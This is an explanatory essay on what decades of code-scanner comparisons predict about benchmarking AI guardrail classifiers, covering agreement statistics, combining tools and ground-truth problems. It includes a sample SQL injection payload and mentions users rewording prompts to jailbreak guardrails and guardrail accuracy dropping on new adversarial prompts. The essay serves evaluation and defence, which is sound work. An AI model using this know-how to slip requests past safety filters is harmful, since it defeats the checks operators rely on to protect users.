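# What disagreement among code security scanners predicts about comparing AI guardrails

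## What code scanners and AI guardrails do, and how they are tested

A code scanner is a program that searches software for security flaws, which are mistakes that let an attacker steal data or take control of a machine. An AI guardrail is a classifier or filter that checks text entering or leaving an AI system, such as a chatbot, and flags or blocks what it classes as harmful or manipulative. Companies sell both kinds of tool, and researchers compare tools of each kind in much the same way. They collect examples with known answers, run several tools on them and rank the tools by their results.

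Comparisons of code scanners go back to the early 2000s but have not established which scanner is best. Scanners often flag different flaws in the same program. Many score well on public tests but worse on real code, and vendors dispute the tests. Guardrail comparisons are only a few years old, so results from scanner comparisons might help predict where guardrail comparisons will go wrong. How much they help depends on how similar scanners and guardrails are.

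### How a scanner finds a flaw

Static application security testing, or SAST, analyses code without running it. Dynamic application security testing, or DAST, sends inputs to a running application and watches its responses. SQL injection, an old and common flaw, shows the difference. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose an online shop has a page where customers look up an order by its reference, and the code behind the page is this:

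```
ref   = request.getParameter("ref")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ref = '" + ref + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `K17` gets order K17, but one who types `K17' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a second condition to the command. Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns every order. The usual fix is to send the command and the value to the database separately, so that nothing in the value can act as a command.

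A SAST tool starts out much as a compiler does, a likeness that researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, draw in *Evaluating Bug Finders*: it takes a program as input, examines the code without executing it and produces a list of reports. For injection flaws it typically works from lists of functions. Sources are functions that bring in data from outside, such as `request.getParameter`. Sinks are functions where such data can do damage, such as `database.execute`. The tool also needs a list of functions that make data safe. It marks `ref` as untrusted on the first line, because the value comes from a source. It extends the mark to `query` on the second line, because `ref` is now part of it. On the third line the marked value reaches a sink, and no cleaning function lies on the path between, so the tool issues a warning with the file, the line number and usually a CWE number. The CWE,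 or Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue of types of software flaw, in which SQL injection is number 89. (The similarly named CVE catalogue lists individual known vulnerabilities in released software.)

Gaps in the lists also cause mistakes. If the shop's programmers wrote their own cleaning function and the tool's list lacks it, the tool warns about sound code. If the data arrives through a web framework that the list of sources omits, the tool misses a real flaw. Not every SAST tool follows data in this way. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, describes techniques that range from simple pattern checks to symbolic execution, which works through a program's possible paths with unknowns in place of actual inputs. A crude pattern rule might flag any query that a program assembles by joining strings,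 even one that contains no outside data. Two SAST tools can therefore disagree about the same three lines of code even when both work as designed.

A DAST tool tests the shop's website without reading its source code. It first crawls the site from the home page, following links and recording every form and input field, until it finds the order page and its `ref` field. It then injects test inputs into that field. A single quotation mark may trigger a database error. A subtler test uses a pair of inputs, `K17' AND '1'='1` and `K17' AND '1'='2`. On a sound page, both should find nothing, since no order has either string as its reference. On the flawed page, the first input returns order K17 and the second returns nothing, because only the first condition is true. The tool detects this difference and issues a warning that gives the page's address and the field, but it cannot identify the line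 of code. It also misses any page that its crawl does not reach.

### How a guardrail handles a request

Chatbots have some safety training, and a guardrail is a separate check on top of it. Most current guardrails are themselves language models, usually much smaller than the model they protect. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) includes an example that shows both places where a guardrail can act. A user sends a picture with the question "How can I steal money from here?" An input guardrail checks the question before the chatbot responds, and the expected verdict is "unsafe", in the category of illegal activity. The guardrail only provides the verdict. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the operator can use it to block the request, route it elsewhere, log it or send it for further review.

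If the operator only logs the flagged question, the chatbot still writes a reply, and an output guardrail checks the reply together with the question. In NVIDIA's example, a reply that declines to help with theft is labeled "safe", while the question stays "unsafe". A reply that suggests a disguise, a fake ID and a way into the vault is labeled "unsafe", and the guardrail adds fraud to the list of violated categories. Because a harmful question can get a harmless reply, a guardrail test has to specify which of the two it scores.

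Inside the guardrail, the text goes into a template. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes how Meta's guardrail of that name wraps each prompt, with or without a reply, in a list of 14 hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons, and then generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Other guardrails return a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guardrail from the French company Mistral AI that takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, along with the text itself. The model computes a raw value *z* for each possible next word, and the guardrail reads only the values for "yes" and "no":

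$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

The score *s* lies between 0 and 1, and the guardrail flags the text if *s* exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. If the value for "yes" is 1 higher than the value for "no", the score is about 0.73. The guardrail would flag that text at the default threshold but not at a threshold of 0.8.

The table lists five of the main models that developers can download and run themselves as of late 2026. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

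| Guardrail | Developer | Released | Parameters | Output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12 billion | Label | Fixed categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | September 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Label: safe, controversial or unsafe | Fixed categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Reasoning and label | Operator writes it |
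| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 4 billion | Label, with reasoning on request | Default, or operator writes it |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 | 3 billion | Score | Operator writes it |

Researchers still use older guardrails for comparison. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from November, compares its own guardrail with Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model from Alibaba that explains its verdicts. IBM has replaced Granite Guardian 3.3 with version 4.1, which checks both inputs and outputs. Some guardrails are narrower, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which SecurityWeek covered at its release alongside Llama Guard 4. It screens for attempts to talk a model out of its rules and for instructions hidden in a document the model will read. Other guardrails are hosted services, which customers use over the internet without having a copy of the model. *BELLS-O*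 (2026) tested several of these, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Lakera Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, alongside general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini.

### Counting the errors

To score a tool, a tester needs ground truth, the set of answers that count as correct. Each case then falls into one of four boxes. Here are invented results for a guardrail on 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful:

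| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless text | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the tool flags (here 80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. A tool that wrongly flags only 5% of harmless texts can still be wrong in more than a third of its flags if harmless texts far outnumber harmful ones. Guardrail papers often report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here about 0.71), which ignores true negatives, the harmless texts that the tool correctly leaves unflagged.

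The same terms apply to scanners, with real flaws in place of harmful text and sound code in place of harmless text. Testers can count texts, but nobody can say how many places in a real program might have held a flaw and did not. Without that number, testers cannot count true negatives or calculate a false positive rate. This is one reason why testers like artificial programs, where every case is either flawed or sound by design, and why studies of real code tend to report precision instead.

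Guardrail testers can always compute a false positive rate, but the result depends heavily on which harmless material they pick. NVIDIA ran its guardrail on three collections of questions about images and assumed that everything in them was safe. The guardrail flagged 3% of 10,500 university-level exam questions, 6% of 5,188 questions about scanned documents and 0.1% of 3,088 questions about school science diagrams. None of these collections resembles the borderline conversations in which users are most likely to notice a wrong refusal.

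Four scanner tests come up again and again in the literature:

- SATE, the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (from 2008): NIST supplies programs, artificial and real, to the makers of SAST tools and studies the warnings; it had run five rounds when *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* laid out plans for a sixth.
- Juliet (2010): a collection of tens of thousands of small artificial programs with known flaws, from the US National Security Agency.
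- WAVSEP (2010): a deliberately flawed web application for testing DAST tools, by the security researcher Shay Chen.
- OWASP Benchmark (2015): a web application in Java with thousands of flawed and sound test cases, for SAST and DAST tools alike, from the web security nonprofit OWASP.

### When a finding carries over

Scanners and guardrails are both imperfect detectors, but a finding about scanners predicts a similar finding about guardrails only if its cause is present in both.

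Code scanners disagree partly because each covers its own selection of flaws. Hermann and colleagues found that most of the 246 analysers target a limited set of weaknesses, though together they cover 161 CWE types. Guardrails with fixed categories also differ in coverage, because their developers chose different categories, so they too should often flag different things. Anyone can check this prediction by running two guardrails on the same prompts. By contrast, a DAST tool may miss half an application because it could not log in and crawl the rest. A guardrail does not crawl, since the application sends it the text. This finding therefore carries over only if something else, such as a limit on input length, hides part of the test from the guardrail in a similar way.

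The rule yields only predictions. They could be wrong if the cause in scanners was misidentified, or if guardrails have another feature that cancels its effect. Four differences between the tools are particular reasons to doubt the predictions.

One difference is that harm depends on a written policy. If two people disagree about the shop's order page, they can type in the attack and see whether other customers' orders come back. No such experiment settles whether a text is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating in the game, which few other sites would mind. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* goes further and says that no single correct set of harm categories exists. Changing the policy can reverse a verdict even on a mundane question. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a request for guidance on supplements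 to lower cholesterol is unsafe under the default policy and safe under a custom one that permits general health advice. People also argue over whether a scanner should warn about a flaw that nobody can exploit, but they can at least test whether an attack works.

Scanners let users switch rules on and off, whereas guardrails like Shieldstral return a score and let users set the threshold for flagging content. Each threshold gives a different recall and false positive rate. Even when a guardrail returns only labels, testers must decide how to count them. *PGuard* counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, whereas Calvi and colleagues score the model once with that label as unsafe and once as safe, then average the two results, so the two papers are in effect testing different tools.

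People write most of a traditional scanner's rules by hand, while a guardrail learns from examples, which may include the test samples or similar ones. *TRACE* (2026) puts Qwen3Guard's training set at 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses; Shieldstral's contains 45.2 million text samples from open-source collections. Mistral's researchers kept their test samples out of training, which rules out plain memorisation of those samples. But the test is still not independent if training used other samples from the same collection, with the same authors and labelling habits. NVIDIA's card lists several data sources under both training and internal testing. Learning from examples makes guardrails more likely than scanners to score high on public tests and lower in real use, a pattern already found in scanners. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial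 Attacks* (2025) reports a similar drop for all ten guardrails it tested. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

Finally, attackers respond to guardrails. A programmer who leaves an injection flaw in a web shop is normally not trying to hide it from the scanner, but a user who wants forbidden text from a chatbot has reason to keep rewording the request until it gets through. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines such jailbreaks as carefully crafted prompts that bypass a model's safety guardrails. Once a wording works, others can copy it, so a guardrail's recall against real users can fall even though the guardrail, its threshold and its published score stay the same.

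## How often tools flag the same things, and what several tools add

Because scanners often flag different flaws, the usual advice is to run several. Whether that helps depends on which flaws the tools all miss as well as which they all find. In real software, a tester can count the shared finds but rarely the shared misses, because nobody has a full list of the program's flaws. Low agreement is therefore easy to show, but it isn't enough to establish that running several tools helps.

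### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two guardrails, A and B, check the same 100 harmful texts. A flags 60, B flags 40, and 30 of the texts are flagged by both. Together they flag 70 and miss 30.

For each real flaw in SATE, the NIST researchers counted how many tools had reported it. More than one tool reported 30 of the 70 correctly flagged flaws, so overlap in this sense was 43%.

The one-way pairwise share is the share of one tool's finds that another tool also makes. It is more useful to someone who owns one tool and is considering buying another. The share depends on which tool's finds are the starting point. B flags 30 of the 60 texts that A flags (50%), while A flags 30 of the 40 that B flags (75%).

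The Jaccard index divides the number of cases that both tools flag by the number that at least one of them flags:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}} = \frac{30}{60 + 40 - 30} = 0.43$$

With two tools and only correct flags, the Jaccard index equals SATE's overlap, but the two measures differ for three or more tools because the Jaccard index compares one pair at a time.

Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic in guardrail papers, also counts the texts that both tools pass. It starts with the share of texts on which the two tools give the same verdict, $p_o$, and corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if each tool kept its flag rate but scattered its flags at random:

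$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A and B give the same verdict on 60 of the 100 texts (30 that both flag and 30 that both pass), so $p_o$ is 0.60. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.52, or 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Many papers describe kappa values using a 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, which calls values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

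Low recall alone can make all of these numbers low, even when the tools look for exactly the same things. If two tools each have recall *r* and their misses are independent, both find *r*² of the cases, and the Jaccard index of their correct flags is *r* / (2 − *r*). That comes to 0.82 for tools with 90% recall, 0.33 for tools with 50% and 0.11 for tools with 20%. The one-way share is *r*. Two scanners that each find a random fifth of the flaws will therefore look as if they specialize in different ones.

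SATE's overlap also depends on how many tools take part. If two independent tools each have 20% recall, both would find 11% of the flaws that they find between them. With eight such tools, 60% of the flaws found would be found by at least two, because seven other tools could also find each flaw. Overlap figures from tests with different numbers of tools are therefore not comparable.

Low recall also lowers kappa when the test includes harmless material. For example, suppose two guardrails each have a 5% false positive rate and make independent errors on a test where a tenth of the texts are harmful. Kappa is 0.46 if both have 80% recall but 0.03 if both have 20% recall, although they give the same verdict on 88% of the texts in both cases.

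Rare positives have a similar effect. The next table keeps both guardrails at 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate and changes only the share of harmful texts:

| Harmful texts | Same verdict | Kappa | Jaccard, all flags | One-way share, all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% |

As harmful texts become rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags, and independent false alarms seldom fall on the same text. Overlap among correct flags stays at 67% in every row because it excludes harmless texts, but computing it requires first working out which flags are correct.

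### Scanners on real programs

*A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java* (Rutar, Almazan and Foster, 2004) tested five tools on a range of Java programs. The tools often found different bugs, and none made another redundant. Their methods also differed; for instance, one matched patterns in the program's text, while another tried to prove that certain errors could not occur. There were far too many warnings to check whether each was correct, so some of the disagreement was probably between false alarms.

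A 2007 trial by the scanner vendor Fortify removed that doubt. Fortify ran five tools, including its own, on one open-source application for blogging and managing web content. One of its researchers checked every reported bug, and the comparison counted only the real ones. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *App-Scanning Security Tools Fall Short*, the findings hardly overlapped, even between tools with a similar approach. Only one vulnerability appeared in all five tools' results. It was a simple case of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in other visitors' browsers.

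Only one tool reported a flaw that let an attacker write to the server's files. One of the tested tools, a fuzzer that sends an application many unexpected inputs, triggered the flaw by accident and overwrote a Windows system file. The test machine would not start afterward. Jacob West, who ran Fortify's security research group, was wary of drawing general conclusions from one application. Caution is also warranted because no tool came close to finding all the bugs, and low recall by itself is enough to produce low overlap.

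SATE 2009 provides actual counts. Okun, Delaitre and Black (2010), in *The Second Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2009*, describe how eight toolmakers ran their SAST tools on open-source programs, two in C and two in Java, each with between 53,000 and 72,000 lines of code. The tools produced 19,287 warnings. The analysts drew up to 30 from each tool's report on a program, judged whether each pointed to a true and significant weakness, and then searched the other tools' reports for warnings about the same weakness. They ended up with 105 true and significant weaknesses:

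| | One tool | Two tools | Three tools | Four tools | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors (22) | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 82% |
| All other types (83) | 41 | 31 | 11 | 0 | 51% |
| All (105) | 45 | 43 | 16 | 1 | 57% |

A buffer error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. It is an old, well-studied flaw with a clear definition, and most of the buffer errors were found by at least two tools. About half of the weaknesses of other types were found by only one. Okun and colleagues attribute the low overlap partly to tools looking for different types of weakness, and note that agreement would have been even lower if they had included false and insignificant warnings. On one of the C programs, the tools ranged from 0.21 to 71.64 warnings per thousand lines.

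The contrast between buffer errors and the rest fits the idea that tools agree more on well-defined flaws, but the sample is small. All 22 buffer errors were in one program. Five tools ran on that program, while only four ran on two of the others, and an extra tool raises overlap regardless of the type of flaw.

The sampling probably also raised every overlap figure, because each additional tool that reported a weakness gave it another chance of entering the sample. Matching the warnings took judgement too, and a second look at the same data raised the number of matches between different tools from 151 to 211. Even so, the tools in SATE 2009 agreed much more than the Fortify trial would suggest. They were all SAST tools, whereas the Fortify trial combined tools that scan code with tools that monitor it as it runs.

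### Missing the same flaws

The 105 weaknesses came almost entirely from the tools' own warnings, so they can't be used to measure what every tool missed. For that, NIST needed a separate list. Security experts from the consultancy Cigital spent about one and a half person-weeks examining two of the four programs, mainly by hand, and listed 13 important weaknesses.

Four tools ran on each of these programs. For six of the 13 weaknesses, none of the tools reported anything related. For six of the other seven, two or three tools did. Overlap was therefore very high, yet the tools together missed nearly half the weaknesses. The analysts defined "related" generously, counting a similar flaw elsewhere in the program. Two of the misses were access control flaws that let a logged-in user without administrator rights do things that only an administrator should. The error there is a missing check,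 and the code contains little that a scanner could use to determine who should be allowed to do what.

Thirteen weaknesses are too few to support a firm conclusion. SATE V, a later round, gives a much larger test because it used artificial programs with known flaws. The *SATE V Report* (Delaitre and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of eight tools on the artificial C and C++ cases. Together, the tools missed 49% of the cases. Of the cases that at least one tool found, half were found by only one. The tools seem to have different strengths, with each adding findings that the others miss.

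The recall of the individual tools suggests otherwise. The eight tools found 20, 18, 18, 17, 10, 8, 4 and 1% of the cases. If their misses had been independent, the share that all eight missed would have been the product of their individual miss rates:

$$0.80 \times 0.82 \times 0.82 \times 0.83 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 0.35$$

The same assumption also gives the share of cases with exactly one finder. The right-hand column below is a calculation from the SATE V tables and not a result that NIST published:

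| Artificial C and C++ cases | SATE V | Independent tools with the same recall |
|---|---|---|
| No tool finds it | 49% | 35% |
| Exactly one tool finds it | about 25% | 40% |
| More than one tool finds it | about 25% | 25% |
| Overlap | about 50% | 38% |

The SATE V tools overlapped more than independent tools would have. Their overlap looked low only because each tool found so few of the cases. Together they found 51% of the cases, 14 percentage points less than would be expected from independent tools with the same recall. If no two tools had found the same case, they would have found 96%.

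The calculation does not show why the tools missed the same flaws. It pools many types of flaw, and the simplest explanation is that none of the tools had a rule for some types. For other types, several tools may have rules that all fail on the same kind of code. Either way, half the finds coming from one tool is not evidence that adding tools will eventually find everything.

### How far guardrails agree

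Comparing results is easier for guardrails than for scanners. Two scanners may report the same flaw on different lines and under different names, so someone has to decide whether the warnings match. Two guardrails that read the same text each give a verdict on the whole text, so testers can compare the verdicts without making that judgement.

The lowest published agreement figures are for classifiers that few people would now buy as guardrails. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers that older safety benchmarks use for scoring, running all of them on the responses of five language models. Comparing six pairs of classifiers on four benchmarks gave 24 kappa values. Of these, 22 were below 0.20, often close to 0, and the other two were 0.384 and 0.331.

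One of these classifiers comes from a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses, another comes from a benchmark that measures how often an attack succeeds, and the other two score toxic language. The 0.384 is for the refusal and attack classifiers, which both bear on whether the model complied with a harmful request. The 0.331 is for the two toxicity classifiers. Gugg and colleagues suspect that shared training data or similar designs explain these two values, but the classifiers in each pair also measure similar things, which would explain the values just as well.

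Positives were also very rare in some of the material. On the hateful prompts in the original version of one benchmark, the benchmark's own classifier flagged 0 to 1.5% of each model's responses. At such rates even two good classifiers can have a kappa near 0, so these results are weak evidence about the guardrails on sale now.

Two other studies from 2026 used models that their developers released as guardrails:

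| Pair | What they judged | Flag rates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | Responses to harmful questions in English | 14% and 20% | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma with each of these two | The same responses | 17%, against 14% and 20% | 0.47 and 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard | Responses to harmful prompts in Bengali and English | 15% and 62% | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard | The prompts themselves | 82% and 89% | 0.16 |

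The first three values come from Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a study of chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Five models each answered 346 harmful questions, once without documents and three times with different kinds of documents. Three guardrails from 2024 then judged the responses: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2. Their overall flag rates were close together, but their rates for particular harms were not:

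| Share of responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| All harms | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

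For every 400 responses about fraud, ShieldGemma flagged about one and the other two guardrails flagged about 60 each. ShieldGemma checks text against four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), none of which covers fraud. The prediction that guardrails with fixed categories would flag different things holds here, and differing coverage appears to be one cause, as it is for scanners. But coverage can't explain all the differences, because Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer responses about assault than the others did, even though its categories include violent crime.

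The Bengali study, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, shows much lower agreement between two newer guardrails, and the large difference in their flag rates limits how high kappa could be. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) wrote or generated 879 harmful prompts about crimes and abuses in Bangladesh, most in Bengali and the rest in English, and collected 15,822 responses from 18 models. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of the responses and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 62.1%. Even if gpt-oss-safeguard had flagged every response that Llama Guard 4 flagged, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.20, twice the observed value of 0.10.

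A one-way share, meaning the fraction of one tool's flags that another tool also raised, is easier to interpret. The published figures imply that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged roughly four in five of the responses that Llama Guard 4 flagged, while Llama Guard 4 flagged only about one in five of those flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard. Islam and colleagues call this a threshold mismatch. Llama Guard 4's flag rate is close to the share of responses that gave full operational detail, while gpt-oss-safeguard's is closer to the share that gave at least partial help.

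On the prompts, mismatched flag rates explain little of the disagreement. The rates were 81.5% and 89.1%, which would allow a kappa of up to 0.70, but the observed kappa was only 0.16. The two guardrails differed over which prompts to pass, and much of that difference depended on how the request was worded. When the user posed as a researcher at an institution and wrote in English, Llama Guard 4 flagged 51.5% of the prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.2%. On casual Bengali mixed with English, Llama Guard 4 did slightly better, flagging 88.9% against 82.5%.

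In the same study, two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the responses by one detailed written rubric, and their kappa was 0.79. The shared rubric may not fully explain their agreement, because they are also larger and more capable than the guardrails. But the result is what one would expect if much of the disagreement between guardrails comes from different definitions of harm. Similarly, scanners in SATE 2009 agreed most on the flaw with the clearest definition.

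### Three ways to combine tools

An operator with several tools needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The union flags a case if any tool flags it, the intersection only if all of them do, and a majority vote if more than half do. The union's recall is at least as high as any single tool's, but so is its false positive rate. The intersection's recall and false positive rate are both at least as low as any single tool's. A majority vote falls between the union and the intersection on both measures.

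How much each rule gains or loses depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Here are invented figures for three guardrails, each with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In the columns for independent errors, a mistake by one guardrail doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely. In the columns for shared errors, 20% of the harmful texts get past all three guardrails, 2% of the harmless texts set off all three, and the remaining errors are independent.

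| Rule | Recall, independent errors | False positives, independent errors | Recall, shared errors | False positives, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail alone | 70% | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| Union | 97% | 14% | 80% | 11% |
| Majority vote | 78% | 0.7% | 77% | 2.3% |
| Intersection | 34% | 0.01% | 54% | 2.0% |

Shared errors remove most of the union's gain in recall but leave most of its false alarms. They hurt the majority vote less, and in this example it still has higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single guardrail.

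That depends on each tool catching more than half of the harmful cases. If three independent scanners each had 20% recall, about the level of the best tool in SATE V, a majority vote would find only 10% of the flaws, while the union would find 49%. Scanner users therefore have good reason to collect all the warnings and sort through them afterwards. Rutar and colleagues proposed a tool that would do some of the sorting by pointing to the places in the code that many tools warn about. Places that only one tool warns about would come last, but these included 45 of the 105 true and significant weaknesses in SATE 2009.

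The best measurement of a union of scanners on real code dates from 2022, when Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran five free tools and a commercial one on 27 C programs. The programs contained 192 known vulnerabilities, most of them real past flaws that researchers had put back into newer versions of the code. Depending on how strictly a detection was scored, single tools missed between 47 and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining tools lowered this to between 30 and 69%, and the share of functions with a warning rose by about 15 percentage points. (A function is a named block of code, and these programs had 55,203 of them.)

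Under the most lenient scoring, the share of vulnerabilities missed falls from 47% to 30%, which means about 33 more are found. The share of functions flagged rises by 15 percentage points, or about 8,300 functions, so a developer would have had to review roughly 250 more functions for each additional vulnerability. Some of those functions may contain flaws that nobody has reported yet, so the extra work may not all be wasted.

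Part of the gain may also be luck. If a warning anywhere in an affected function counts as a detection, flagging another 15% of the functions at random would have produced about 7 of those 17 percentage points. Combined tools should therefore have to outperform a single tool that produces as many warnings, not just the same tool at its usual settings. As in SATE V, every tool also missed some of the same vulnerabilities. Lipp and colleagues found that these were especially ones other than classic memory errors.

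Guardrail studies provide less evidence. *RAG-Safety-Bench* counts a response as unsafe if at least two of its three guardrails flag it. This gives the vote's flag rate but not its recall, because the vote is also used as the correct answer. At least two guardrails flagged 17% of the responses. Based on the published flag rates and kappas, an estimated 26% were flagged by at least one guardrail and about 7% by all three. The apparent rate of unsafe responses therefore varies almost fourfold with the choice of rule, but only between 14% and 20% with the choice of a single guardrail. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend using several guardrails where possible, but their data cannot show which of these rates is closest to the true rate.

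The Bengali prompts allow an estimate of recall, because all of them are meant to be harmful. Llama Guard 4 missed 18.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 10.9%. The kappa of 0.16 implies that both missed about 4%, or some 35 of the 879 prompts. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 2%. Recall was about 96% when a flag from either guardrail counted, compared with 89% for the better guardrail alone, and about 75% when both had to flag the prompt. As in SATE V, the tools missed the same items more often than chance predicts, but here each tool caught so many that both missed only a few.

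This is a real gain in recall, but the test contained no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure the false positive rate of either guardrail or of the two together. A guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Before adding a second guardrail, an operator would want to know whether the first could reach 96% by itself with a lower threshold or a broader written policy, and how many false alarms that would produce.

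*Evaluating Bug Finders* recounts that the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software ran nine tools on about 60,000 artificial cases covering 177 types of flaw. The agency concluded that sophisticated use of several tools would find more weaknesses and also lower the false positive rate. Simply combining all the tools' warnings cannot do both. But the agency also found that the ranking of the tools changed from one type of flaw to another, so a user who knows the rankings can rely on each tool only for the types it handles well.

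Guardrails differ by type of harm in much the same way, and a majority vote that doesn't account for this can flag fewer responses than a single guardrail. ShieldGemma flags almost none of the fraud responses, so a two-out-of-three vote in practice requires both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to flag a response. The vote flagged 13.0% of the fraud responses, fewer than either of those two did alone. The same happened with financial crimes and cyberattacks. If only the guardrails with a relevant policy voted, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would be the only ones voting on fraud, and the operator would have to decide whether one flag is enough. Requiring both would flag about 13% of the fraud responses, and accepting either would flag about 18%.

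## What counts as a finding, and who decides it is correct

To say that two tools agree, a tester has to decide which of their reports refer to the same thing and which are correct. For scanners, both decisions proved harder than the testers expected. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) describes how NIST planned the first SATE around a master list of the flaws in six programs. Analysts would merge all warnings about the same flaw and mark each warning as true or false. But the tools produced 47,925 warnings, and one analyst needed about 40 hours for 500 of them. At that pace, the full set would have taken one person almost two years. NIST dropped the master list, and after the analysis it replaced the labels "true" and "false" with "confirmed" and "unconfirmed".

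More time would have helped, but only partly. In many cases two tools, or two analysts, could disagree without either being wrong.

### One flaw, five names

The analyst with the 500 warnings was Steve Christey of MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CWE. His chapter in the same volume includes an example much like this:

```
1  data   = GetUntrustedBuffer()
2  height = GetUntrustedInteger()
3  width  = GetUntrustedInteger()
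4  buf    = malloc(height * width)
5  memmove(buf, data, 512)
```

The program receives data, a height and a width from outside. Line 4 reserves height × width bytes of memory, and line 5 copies 512 bytes of the data into it. In a 32-bit program, a product above 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from zero. If an attacker sends a height of 4 and a width of 1,073,741,849, the program calculates 100 instead of 4,294,967,396. It reserves 100 bytes, copies 512 bytes into them and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the attacker picks sizes with a large product that doesn't wrap around, `malloc` may fail and return a null pointer, which the program doesn't check for, so it crashes on line 5.

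Christey lists five CWE entries that fit this code:

| CWE | What a tool might report | Likely line |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | The multiplication can wrap around | 4 |
| 122 | The copy runs past the end of the reserved memory | 5 |
| 130 | The stated size does not match the data | 4 or 5 |
| 252 | The program does not check whether `malloc` failed | 4 |
| 476 | The program uses an empty address | 5 |

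According to Christey, this is arguably one bug (the program trusts the sizes), two bugs (it trusts the height and it trusts the width), two different bugs (the overflow and the crash), or five bugs.

If one scanner reports CWE-190 (integer overflow) on line 4 and another reports CWE-122 (heap buffer overflow) on line 5, a script that matches warnings by CWE number and line would find no overlap. A person who traces the code would probably match them, because the first mistake leads to the second. But the code can reserve too little memory even when the multiplication doesn't wrap around. A height and width of 10 reserve only 100 bytes, so a programmer who fixed only the multiplication would leave the buffer overflow in place. Christey thought such chains may have made the tools' overlap in SATE look smaller than it was.

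Okun and colleagues estimated that only 1/8 to 1/3 of all weaknesses were simple, meaning that an analyst could tie them to one or two statements and a single CWE number. They had worked through the warnings but did not publish a count behind the estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, matching most flaws takes judgement.

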